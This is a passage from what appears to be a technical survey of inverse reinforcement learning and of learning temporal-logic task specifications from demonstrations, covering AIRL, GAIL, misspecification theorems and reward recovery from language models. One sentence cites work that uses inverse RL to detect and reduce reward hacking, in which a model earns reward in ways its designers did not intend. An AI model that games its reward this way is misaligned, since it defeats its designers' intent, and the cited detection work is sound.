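Another response to the ambiguity, proposed by Alberto Metelli and co-authors, is to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as avoiding the ambiguity by postponing the choice of a reward. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the idea was already implicit in Ng and Russell's paper, and a 2021 paper by Metelli and co-authors was the first to analyse how much data estimating the set requires.

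*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the set explicitly for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Choose any values $V_t(s)$ and any non-negative penalties $A_t(s,a)$, with a penalty of zero for each action the demonstrator takes. The feasible rewards are then

$$r_t(s,a)=V_t(s)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')-A_t(s,a).$$

This is Cao and colleagues' formula with the penalty in place of the log probability. If a demonstrator makes occasional mistakes, we can infer how much worse the other actions are from how often they occur. A perfect demonstrator never takes those actions, so their penalties could be anything, including zero.

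Measuring the error in such an estimate requires a distance between sets. The 2023 paper uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. It also shows that small errors in the estimated dynamics and policy move the feasible set only a little. Methods that pick a single reward often lack this stability.

The problem is harder when the learner has only recorded data and cannot experiment, because the demonstrator may never have tried some actions, so their effects are unknown. One can still define the set of rewards that are feasible under every possibility for the missing dynamics, and a larger set of rewards that are feasible under at least one. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves that, under reasonable conditions, the original definition of feasibility makes the first set too restricted to be worth learning, and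 it proposes new definitions.

The feasible set answers the inverse problem by including every reward consistent with the demonstrations, but a robot needs a single reward to maximise, so it still requires a rule for choosing one from the set.

### What neural networks did with the reward

Nobody could solve the soft Bellman equations for robots with many joints or list useful features for them by hand. In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel represented the reward with a neural network. The learning rule is still observed minus expected, but the expectation now comes from samples. A policy learns to produce paths that score well under the current reward, and the algorithm reweights those paths to correct for the difference between the policy and the model. This yields a reward, but Fu, Luo and Levine report in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial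 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that such methods needed special adjustments for each domain and learned inefficiently because they compared whole paths.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which learns a policy without recovering a reward. It trains two networks against each other. The discriminator estimates whether a state-action pair came from the demonstrator or the learner, and the learner is a policy trained to make its pairs hard to distinguish from the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator produces a pair three times as often as the learner, the best discriminator assigns it to the demonstrator with probability 0.75, and the learner does better by producing it more often. GAIL made large gains over earlier methods that work without a model of the dynamics.

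Once the learner matches the demonstrator, GAIL's optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Used as a reward, this constant is as uninformative as the zero reward. GAIL recovers a policy, and Fu and colleagues stress that this was its only aim.

Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the contest but restricts the discriminator to the form

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

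where $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $f$ is the function to learn. The output still settles at 0.5, but now this implies that $e^{f}=\pi$, so $f$ ends up as the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. If $f$ may depend freely on the state and action, that is the second row of the coin-and-prize table again. It rewards each action for being what the demonstrator would have done in the original environment, so it is of little use anywhere else.

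Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The reward $g$ sees only the state, while $h$ is free to absorb any shaping. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, outcomes are certain and the states link up as described above, then $g$ is the true reward plus a constant and $h$ is the value function plus a constant. (Cao and colleagues later found the original linking condition imprecise about which actions the agent needs, and supplied a corrected one.)

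The first test used random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, in which the only reward came from acting in one particular state. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward, which led to an optimal policy after Fu and colleagues changed the dynamics. The version that could also reward actions did only slightly better than random behaviour. In the second test, a point had to reach a target in a maze by going around the left of a wall during training and around the right afterwards. Only the state-only version reached the target consistently, because the other learned rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

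In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained new policies for the damaged body. GAIL does not provide a reward for training a new policy, so they reused its old one.

| What the damaged ant used | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, reward depends only on the state | 130.3 |
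| Adversarial guided cost learning, state only | −43.4 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning, state and action | −44.8 |
| GAIL's original policy | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant turned its body and crawled forwards on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in no demonstration. It did not move forwards with any of the alternatives. This is good evidence that a learned reward can still work after a change that makes a copied policy fail. However, the score was well under half of that achieved with the true reward. The simulated demonstrator was also trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not test the method on human mistakes.

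Restricting the reward to states also has drawbacks. On an ordinary imitation task with a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not, while the demonstrator scored 1811.2. A reward on states alone cannot penalize effort or represent tasks that depend on the path, such as the drying rule. Skalse and Abate show that without such a restriction, none of the standard models of the demonstrator guarantees a reward that transfers to new dynamics or a new discount, and only transfer to a new starting state is easy.

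### Preferences or mistakes?

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer who has seen the complete policy $\pi$ looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

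Every possible reward belongs to such a pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. The usual defence against absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they list three pairs that score very well:

- The reward is zero, and the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.
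- The reward is 1 for each action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks whatever pays most immediately.
- The reward is the negative of the previous one, and the planner picks whatever pays least.

For a demonstrator who takes the coin, the three explanations are a reflex, a love of pressing "sure", and a hatred of pressing it combined with a tendency to do what one hates. No pair that produces $\pi$ can be much simpler than these. Anyone who has a program for $p$ and $R$ can compute $\pi$ by running $p$ on $R$, so the pair must contain at least about as much information as $\pi$. The three pairs add only a few instructions to $\pi$. A realistic account of a person describes their wishes and biases separately, which takes more information than the behaviour requires, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer.

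Even if an observer could exclude these degenerate pairs, they would still have to consider a version of the realistic account with a negated reward and a planner that negates it again before planning. This version produces the same policy with a program that is hardly any longer, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of what they want in the realistic account.

Part of the argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest, so the claims cover only "reasonable" languages. I think the sign reversal is still a problem, since only a contrived language would need a lot of code to express a minus sign. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either, because the planner can be wrong in all of them.

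Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can't determine from behaviour alone what counts as a preference or a mistake, and so needs normative assumptions. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree that someone is acting irrationally. Existing methods make such an assumption too. The exponential rule treats less frequent choices as probable mistakes, which excludes the mirror image, in which the person has the opposite reward and consistently acts against it. In practice, it matters how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes useless.

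### How much error can the model of the demonstrator tolerate?

Skalse and Abate answered this question for three standard models, assuming the observer knows the demonstrator's complete policy and the correct dynamics. They asked whether the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| The observer assumes that the demonstrator | Best policies are right if the demonstrator really | Whole ranking is right if the demonstrator really |
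|---|---|---|
| acts optimally | takes all the optimal actions and no others | (no guarantee) |
| follows the exponential rule with $Q^*$ | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | follows the rule with any rationality coefficient |
| maximises causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | does so with any weight on entropy |

If the condition in the middle row holds, an observer can find the best policy despite being wrong about the exact pattern of the demonstrator's mistakes. But the condition can fail. Suppose that, on the earlier map with a direct road and a fork with two routes from A to B, the direct road has a total reward of −2 and each route through the fork has −2.1. A demonstrator who maximises causal entropy heads for the fork 64 per cent of the time, because two of the three routes go that way. An observer who assumes the exponential rule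 with $Q^*$ will wrongly infer that the fork is the better choice.

The rationality coefficient mattered a great deal in the Bayesian examples because the observer had to weigh each choice as evidence. An observer who has the complete policy doesn't need to do this, so the last column is consistent with those examples.

The learned reward is more sensitive to errors in the discount and the dynamics. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who has these nearly right is not guaranteed a nearly right ranking of policies, although they had presumed otherwise in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 the opposite ranking, while unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For all three models, any error in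 the discount or the dynamics, however small, can put the learned reward at least 0.5 from the true one.

They explain the discount result with a choice between a direct route and a detour, and we can add numbers to their example. Under the first reward function, the direct route takes one step and gives 1, while the detour takes two steps and gives 0, then 1. The second reward function also gives 1 for the direct route, but gives 90 for the first step of the detour and −99 for the second. With a discount of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9 under both functions, so an observer can't tell them apart. With a discount of 0.89, the detour is worth 0.89 under the first function but 1.89 under the second. If the demonstrator has the first reward function, discounts at 0.89 and takes the direct route, an observer who assumes 0.9 may infer the second function, under which the same demonstrator would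 take the detour.

Errors about probabilities have a similar effect. In the coin-and-prize problem, a gamble with a 0.10 chance of winning has an average value of 0.2 whether the prize is worth 2 and failure 0, or the prize is worth 902 and failure −100. If the real chance of winning is 0.11, the average rises to 0.22 in the first case and to 10.22 in the second.

These are worst cases, and the second reward in each pair looks absurd. A prior or a penalty on large rewards would exclude both. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may restore some guarantees, provided the true reward is still allowed. The theorems therefore show that the accuracy of an inferred reward depends on the restriction, which many papers treat as a technical detail. They don't show that inferred rewards are usually wrong.

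A further theorem shows that a small error in the observed policy can make a demonstrator with very weak preferences look like one with the opposite preferences, because both act almost at random. Every finite set of demonstrations contains such errors. Requiring all rewards to have a fixed size doesn't help, since a reward can be large and still consist almost entirely of shaping.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also reviews attempts to improve the models. Some researchers replaced the usual discounting with hyperbolic discounting, a pattern psychologists observe in which people are especially impatient about the near future. Others allowed for attitudes to risk. Chan and co-authors (2021) confirmed experimentally that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward and that a more accurate model reduces them.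 Shah and co-authors (2019) instead tried to learn the planner from data, but met significant practical difficulties.

### A demonstrator who wants to be understood

In all the methods so far, the demonstrator behaves as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors instead model a game between a person and a robot in which both receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward during the game, and the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal it.

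*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises a central result of the original paper: a person who acts as well as possible in isolation, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes, may not be playing the game well. Suppose the coin is worth 1, and the robot thinks the prize is equally likely to be worth 8 or −8. If the gamble has a one in ten chance of yielding the prize, a person with either reward does best by taking the coin, so the robot learns nothing. If the robot then has to choose at even odds, it also takes the coin, because the gamble is worth 0 on average. Now suppose that both expect a person who likes the prize to gamble in the first round. That person gets 0.2 less on average in that round, but the robot then gambles at even odds, which is worth 4 to the person instead of 1.

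Hadfield-Menell and co-authors showed that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent with incomplete information. Each action in the new problem has to specify what the person would do under every possible reward, so the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of rewards. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the person knows everything relevant to remove this exponential factor without losing optimality. Their version of the Bellman equation also no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational. In the larger problems this let them solve, the modelled person did teach, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting the person's actions as lessons.

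Teaching can resolve some ambiguities that passive observation can't, because the person can choose actions that distinguish between the candidate rewards. The robot still needs a model of how the person acts, so teaching doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. A robot that assumes it is being taught will also misread someone who isn't teaching. In the example, it would take an idle gamble as proof that the person loves prizes.

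### Recovering what a language model learned

Language models are an unusual test case because researchers can train one on a known reward and then try to infer that reward from its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second network scores highly. The text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of one) is the action.

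In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) ran this test on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They built a reward model that penalises toxic text and trained the language models on it. They then inferred a new reward, without using the first, from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one non-toxic from the trained model and one toxic from the original model. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the network's internal features. They found the weights with a maximum margin method based on those of Abbeel and Ng and of Ratliff and colleagues, which penalises ranking a toxic response above a non-toxic one twice as heavily as it credits the correct order.

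The recovered reward correctly classified text as toxic or non-toxic 84 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one, slightly better than the original reward in both cases. New language models trained on the recovered reward did at least as well on toxicity tests as those trained on the original.

These results are weaker evidence of recovery than the percentages make them seem. Joselowitz and colleagues chose the pairs by toxicity, so they built the purpose of the training into the method, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know that purpose. Also, a reward that predicts the labels better than the original can't be a faithful copy of it. In a simpler experiment with 500 short sentences, the recovered reward identified most examples correctly, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. The paper lists the ambiguity of the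 reward among its findings. *IR³* (2026) later applied related ideas to auditing, using contrastive inverse reinforcement learning to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict each next token of good example responses. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, with no discount, this is equivalent to a simplified form of inverse soft-Q learning, an existing inverse reinforcement learning method. The paper then extracts a reward for every token from the fine-tuned model, compares it with a baseline, and uses the result to train the model further by reinforcement learning.

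Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so with no discount, Cao and colleagues' formula makes such a reward equal to each token's log probability plus $v(s)-v(s')$. Over a complete response, the $v$ terms cancel except at the two ends. If finished texts have no further value, the total for a response is its log probability plus a constant for the prompt, and the ambiguity affects only how the total is divided among the tokens. The dynamics of writing also never change, so the transfer problem that made the ant's copied policy fail doesn't arise in the same form. But this total ranks responses only by how likely the fine-tuned model is to write them, so if the examples contain a common mistake, the reward will favour it.

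Language models can also infer rewards. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write candidate rewards as code, keep the candidates that best explain an expert's recorded paths, and ask the model to improve them. They tested the method on simulated robots, grid worlds with written instructions, and tasks in Android phone apps. The rewards were accurate, and policies trained on them performed strongly compared with imitation methods and with policies trained on the true reward. A person can read and check such a reward, unlike the weights of AIRL's network. Different programs can still fit the same recordings, but a reader may notice when one rewards the wrong thing.

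## Why learn logical specifications, and how did the first methods do it?

People can read logical formulas, as they can read GRACE's reward programs, but researchers also had other reasons to begin inferring formulas from demonstrations. In 2017, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues raised three objections to learned rewards.

The first is about memory. As the drying rule showed, an ordinary reward can't represent such a task unless the state already includes the relevant history. Suppose an observer leaves out the "wet" flag and watches a robot step into water, go to a brown tile and then recharge. If tile colours are the only features, the natural explanation for the detour is that brown tiles carry a reward. A robot that optimised this reward would detour to brown tiles even when dry.

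The second complaint is that maximizing the sum of two rewards may not accomplish both tasks. Suppose one reward gives 10 for reaching a recharge tile and another gives −1 for touching lava. On its own, the first sends the robot to recharge and the second keeps it off the lava. Suppose the two are then added on a map where the direct route takes two moves and crosses lava on the first, while a safe detour takes six. With a discount of 0.9 per move, the direct route is worth $8.1-0.9=7.2$ and the detour 5.3, so the robot crosses the lava. Raising either the penalty to 5 or the discount to 0.99 makes it take the detour. But multiplying the lava reward by 5 doesn't change which policies are best for that reward alone, so a learner that studies each task separately can't tell which scale to use.

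Specifications can be combined without choosing how to scale them. If we treat each task as a reward of 1 or 0, "A and B" is $\min(\varphi_A,\varphi_B)$ and "A or B" is $\max(\varphi_A,\varphi_B)$. Every path through lava now scores 0, however quickly it reaches the recharge tile. One drawback is that a robot that has already touched lava scores 0 whatever it does next, so it has no reason to avoid the rest. Specifications also cannot directly express matters of degree, such as "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that one can often restate such goals. For instance, if a runner risks losing at every time step, the task "win the race" already makes it run as fast as it can.

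Their third complaint is that a fixed reward can encode a different task when the workspace changes. They removed the water and drying tiles from the grid and applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations of "recharge and avoid lava". With a discount of 0.69, the learned reward led to a path that avoided the lava and recharged. They then deleted one recharge tile and kept the reward and the discount. The best path under that reward now went through the lava, although a safe path to another recharge tile existed. This is a single constructed example, and a larger penalty for lava would have prevented this failure. But demonstrations on one map only loosely limit how bad lava is compared with a delayed recharge, and a formula that forbids lava doesn't require that comparison.

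### Tasks that no reward on the given states can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) formalized the complaint about memory in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where they asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They considered three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of paths. For each, they proved that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

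Their simplest example is a robot on a grid whose task is always to move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes these four better than all others. This is easiest to see if the robot may start on any square. If "always left" is optimal, then moving left attains the maximum in the Bellman equation on every square. If "always up" is also optimal, so does moving up. A robot that zigzags between left and up then picks an optimal action at every step, so its policy is as good as the four acceptable ones.

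Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time test for whether a suitable reward exists. It computes how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A policy's value is the sum of these visits weighted by the rewards, so requiring the acceptable policies to have equal value, and more than their neighbours, gives a list of linear conditions on the reward. A linear program then finds the reward with the widest margin between the two groups. If the margin is positive, that reward is suitable, and otherwise none exists. They ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

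These results depend partly on a strict definition, which requires all acceptable policies to have exactly equal value. If acceptable policies only need a higher value than every unacceptable one, rewards can express more tasks, but still not all. A further theorem shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which supports the complaint about changing workspaces. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later gave exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks.

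### Why not add the memory to the state?

But if the state also records the robot's last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move expresses "always move in the same direction". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues' restrictions apply to rewards that are Markov in the same states as the environment. They do not show that rewards in general are too weak.

This reply is convincing for a designer who knows the task. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia argue, it doesn't help an observer who doesn't yet know what the state should record. Recording everything is also impractical, since ten steps with four possible moves each allow more than a million action sequences.

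When a learner searches over specifications, each candidate formula supplies the memory the task needs. The formula corresponds to an automaton whose state records everything about the past that matters to that formula. The learner pairs the states of the world with the states of the automaton, which makes the task Markov again, so ordinary planning methods apply. For the grid task, the five-state automaton gives at most $64\times5=320$ pairs. The search becomes the hard part, because there are infinitely many formulas and no gradient that leads from one to the next.

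The first methods used linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Its operators look forward in time, unlike the ones in the earlier formula for the grid task:

- $G\,a$, "globally $a$": $a$ holds now and at every later step.
- $F\,a$, "eventually $a$": $a$ holds now or at some later step.
- $X\,a$, "next $a$": $a$ holds at the next step.
- $a\;U\;b$, "$a$ until $b$": $b$ holds at some point, and $a$ holds at every step before that.

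### Counting violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, posed the problem for agents in MDPs. They were interested in teaching machines ethical behaviour, where a human instructor must be able to understand and correct what the machine has learned.

Their method needs a measure of how well a formula explains a demonstration. Simply checking whether the path satisfies the formula is too crude, because it treats a robot that touched lava once like a robot that never left the lava. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead count how many time steps one would have to delete before the remaining path satisfied the formula. If $N$ is the set of deleted steps, the violation cost is

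$$\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\xi)=\min_{N:\ \xi\setminus N\ \text{satisfies}\ \varphi}\ \sum_{t\in N}\gamma^t.$$

The rule $G\,\neg\text{red}$ forbids ever touching lava. With a penalty of 1 per step in lava and a discount of 0.9, an endless path that touches lava only at step 2 has a total penalty of $0.9^2=0.81$, while one that stays in lava from the start has a total penalty of 10.

To score a policy instead of a path, they pair the MDP with the formula's automaton. At each step the automaton either reads the new state as usual, moving from $q$ to $q'$, or ignores it at a cost of 1. The expected violation cost of a policy then satisfies a Bellman-style equation:

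$$\mathrm{Viol}(s,q)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s,q)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min\big\{1+\gamma\,\mathrm{Viol}(s',q),\ \gamma\,\mathrm{Viol}(s',q')\big\}.$$

A formula scores well if the demonstrator violates it much less than an agent who acts at random. The comparison is necessary because every path satisfies a formula that is always true. That formula has a cost of zero for the demonstrator and for the random agent, so it gains nothing. Ng and Russell's third algorithm made a similar comparison in its first round, when it looked for reward weights that favoured the demonstrator over a random policy. (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe the comparison as one between an optimal agent and a random one, but Kasenberg and Scheutz score the recorded behaviour itself.)

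The score has two versions. The state-based version uses the states that occurred and assumes random behaviour after the recording ends. The action-based version treats the recorded actions as a partial policy and calculates the violations expected from it.

A game called SlimChance shows why the difference matters. It has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01, and "notry" never does. The demonstrator's task was $G\,\text{good}$, "always be in the good state", so it tried at every step. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it succeeded once. With the state-based score, 18 of 20 runs of the search returned $G\,\bot$, "always do the impossible", which scored as well as the true formula. With the action-based score, all 20 runs found the true formula. The state-based score depends on outcomes, so it doesn't separate the demonstrator's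 intention from luck. The 2008 maximum entropy model had a similar problem with the gamble.

Kasenberg and Scheutz used genetic programming to search for formulas. The search starts with a population of 100 formulas. In each of 50 generations, it mutates formulas, swaps parts between them, and keeps those that explain the demonstrations well or are short. It returns every formula for which no shorter formula explains the demonstrations better. To keep the search manageable, they allowed only formulas that begin with $G$.

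Their second test, CleaningWorld, had 77 states and five actions. A robot with a small battery had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean, which they wrote as $G((X\,\text{vacuum})\;U\;\text{roomClean})$. The world is deterministic, so all three demonstrations were identical. The robot vacuumed, recharged and vacuumed again, and one unit of dirt was still left after ten steps. Every run of the search returned $G\,\text{roomClean}$ ("the room is always clean") and $G\,F\,\text{roomClean}$ ("the room is clean again and again"), so the method inferred a goal that the robot never reached in the demonstrations. No run returned the formula that had generated the behaviour, which is longer than $G\,F\,\text{roomClean}$ and scored worse.

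Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler $G\,\text{roomClean}$ describes the behaviour better than the original formula, since both lead to the same actions. That is fair within CleaningWorld, but the reason for learning a specification was to use it elsewhere, and the two formulas could lead to different actions in a room that the robot could also clean without vacuuming.

The method was slow, with the action-based search taking about six minutes for SlimChance, which has two states, and just over nine hours for CleaningWorld. Kasenberg and Scheutz conclude that it would be intractable for much larger problems. They also concede that a plain reward could express the task in both tests, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably have found it faster. Neither test required memory, so the experiments show that the method can infer a formula from demonstrations, but not that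 a formula is better than a reward.

### Explaining detours

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, drew more on optimal control. They worked with robot arms and drones, whose positions vary continuously and whose movements are predictable. Most earlier methods for learning formulas needed examples of failure as well as success, but some failures are undesirable to demonstrate, such as spilling drinks when teaching a robot waiter. Chou and colleagues used only successful demonstrations. They assumed that the demonstrator minimises a cost, such as path length, while satisfying an unknown formula.

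This assumption makes up for the lack of failed demonstrations. A detour takes extra effort, so if a demonstrator makes one, the task must have required it. The same reasoning led an observer of the grid robot to suspect a drying rule.

They apply it first to the fine detail of the path. The learner has to find out where the important regions are as well as which rules apply to them. Suppose the requirement to enter or avoid a region becomes a set of inequalities $g_i(\xi)\le0$. If a path $\xi$ has the lowest cost $c$ among all nearby paths that obey the constraints, it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard result in optimisation:

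$$\nabla c(\xi)+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\xi)=0,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\qquad \lambda_i\,g_i(\xi)=0.$$

The first condition means that any small change that would lower the cost would violate a constraint. The last means that a constraint can block such a change only if the path touches its boundary. A path that bends in open space cannot be the shortest one nearby, because cutting the corner would shorten it. So if the demonstrator's path bends, some region must have an edge at the bend. In a small test, a demonstrator left the straight line to a goal in order to enter a box. When given the form of the rule, Chou and colleagues' method recovered the box. An earlier method, TeLEx, which looks for formulas that fit the data tightly, gave different boxes on different runs.

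Kalman asked which costs make a given controller optimal. Here the cost is at least partly known, and the question is which constraints make the path optimal. These local conditions can't settle the logic, however, since they say nothing about whether the demonstrator needed to visit a region in the first place. For this Chou and colleagues use a search with counterexamples:

1. Look for a formula with $n$ parts that every demonstration satisfies, along with regions for which every demonstration meets the KKT conditions.
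2. For each demonstration, look for a much cheaper path that also satisfies the formula. "Much cheaper" means costing less than $c(\xi)/(1+\delta)$, where the demonstrator's cost is at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest possible.
3. If no such path exists, stop and return the formula.
4. Otherwise the cheaper path must break the real task, since the real task has no path that cheap. Add it to a list of paths that the formula has to reject, and return to step 1.
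5. If step 1 has no solution, increase $n$ by one and start again.

Step 1 is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which operator is at each place in the formula and which regions the path is in at each moment. Because $n$ starts small, the method returns the shortest formula that explains the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues prove this for a planner that always finds a lower-cost path if one exists. In their harder experiments, they used a faster planner without that guarantee.

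The method can fail to find a rule when the most efficient behavior already obeys it. In one experiment, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the method learned everything except that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the most efficient route on that map passed the coffee machine first. In a second demonstration, on a different map, the robot doubled back to visit the coffee machine before the goal, even though going through the goal first would have been more efficient. From the two demonstrations together, the method learned the complete formula. Seeing a demonstrator in two environments helps identify a specification for the same reason that it helps identify a reward.

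A learner could also choose the second map itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested that an apprentice might pose new problems for the demonstrator to solve. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) continues research on asking questions.

In a more realistic test, a person demonstrated twice in virtual reality how a robot arm with seven joints should prepare a drink. The arm had to press a button on a tap, grasp the cup and deliver it to the customer, keeping it level after grasping it. Chou and colleagues gave the method rough estimates of where the regions were. The method found the correct formula on the third attempt, and each attempt took 30 minutes. The first two formulas allowed the arm to reach the button and the cup in either order, which the planner exposed by finding more efficient paths that visited the cup first. The method also ignored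 a spare cup and an alternative place to hand over the drink, although both demonstrations had passed through that place.

In the last experiment, a simulated drone visited three regions around a building without hitting it. The method took 44 minutes to learn the exact formula, regions and cost function weights from four demonstrations. With only one demonstration, it confused the building with one of the regions to visit.

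These tasks are much harder than CleaningWorld, and several require memory, since a robot's position doesn't show whether it has already been to the mug. But the method makes a stronger assumption about the demonstrator. Chou and colleagues have to set $\delta$ in advance, and for the arm they set it to 0.7. A lower-cost path then counts as a counterexample only if its cost is less than 59 per cent of the demonstrator's. The test would therefore miss a rule if breaking it would have cut the demonstrator's cost by only a quarter. Every demonstration also has to succeed, so a robot that slipped into the lava would mislead the method. If the cost function is unknown as well, the search may never finish. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues later dropped the assumptions of near-optimal behaviour and predictable movement, using a search guided by surprise.

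### Probabilities for formulas

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues assigned probabilities to formulas. They noted that someone who watches a friend play a quest-based video game can usually tell whether a mission has succeeded long before they can play well themselves. Shah and colleagues wanted a machine that similarly learns to judge success before it learns to do the task.

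They made the set of formulas finite with three templates, which they chose from a list of patterns that Matthew Dwyer and co-authors had described in 1999. Some conditions must always hold, some subtasks must eventually be complete, and some subtasks must come before others:

$$\varphi=\bigwedge_{\tau\in T}G\,\tau\ \ \wedge\bigwedge_{w\in W_1}(\pi_w\Rightarrow F\,\omega_w)\ \ \wedge\bigwedge_{(v,w)\in W_2}\big(\pi_v\Rightarrow(\neg\omega_w\;U\;\omega_v)\big).$$

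The large $\wedge$ joins many clauses with "and". The proposition $\omega_w$ means that subtask $w$ is complete, and $\pi_w$ means that the situation requires it. For instance, a fork needs to be on the table only if the meal requires one. The last group of clauses forbids completing $w$ until $v$ is complete. The designer supplies the list of conditions and subtasks, so learning the task means choosing the sets $T$, $W_1$ and $W_2$.

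The prior includes each possible condition and each subtask with probability 0.8. For the ordering, Shah and colleagues tried three priors. The first puts all the subtasks in a single random sequence. The second cuts a random sequence into separate chains, with a 30 per cent chance of a cut after each subtask, and does not constrain the order between chains. The third builds branching trees, in which each subtask must come before everything on the branches below it.

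The likelihood is unusual because it contains no model of the world or of how the demonstrator makes decisions. It assumes only that the demonstrations are acceptable. Suppose a formula has $N$ clauses. Each is either true or false of a given path, which makes $2^N$ combinations, and only one of them satisfies the whole formula. If all combinations were equally likely, satisfying the formula by accident would have a probability of $2^{-N}$. Shah and colleagues therefore favour the stricter of two formulas that a demonstration satisfies:

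$$\frac{P(\xi\mid\varphi_1)}{P(\xi\mid\varphi_2)}=\frac{2^{N_1}}{2^{N_2}}.$$

If one formula has five clauses and the other three, each demonstration that satisfies both shifts the odds by a factor of 4 towards the stricter one. After ten such demonstrations, the factor is about a million. A demonstration that breaks a formula counts heavily against it without ruling it out. Shah and colleagues set this penalty so that one failure would cancel the support of four successes. They adapted the idea from Joshua Tenenbaum's "size principle", under which examples that fit both a narrow and a broad hypothesis favour the narrow one.

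For comparison, they tried a likelihood that depends only on whether the demonstration satisfies the formula. It worked worse because simple formulas that rule out very little fitted every demonstration and had a higher prior probability.

The assumption behind the factor of 2 is reasonable for some clauses and poor for others. If someone puts down a fork and a spoon without thinking about the order, the fork will come first roughly half the time. But nearly every path avoids a threat in a far corner that no sensible route approaches, and the method still treats each path as equally strong evidence for a rule. The entropy-based likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2017) instead uses the dynamics to work out how often random actions would satisfy the task.

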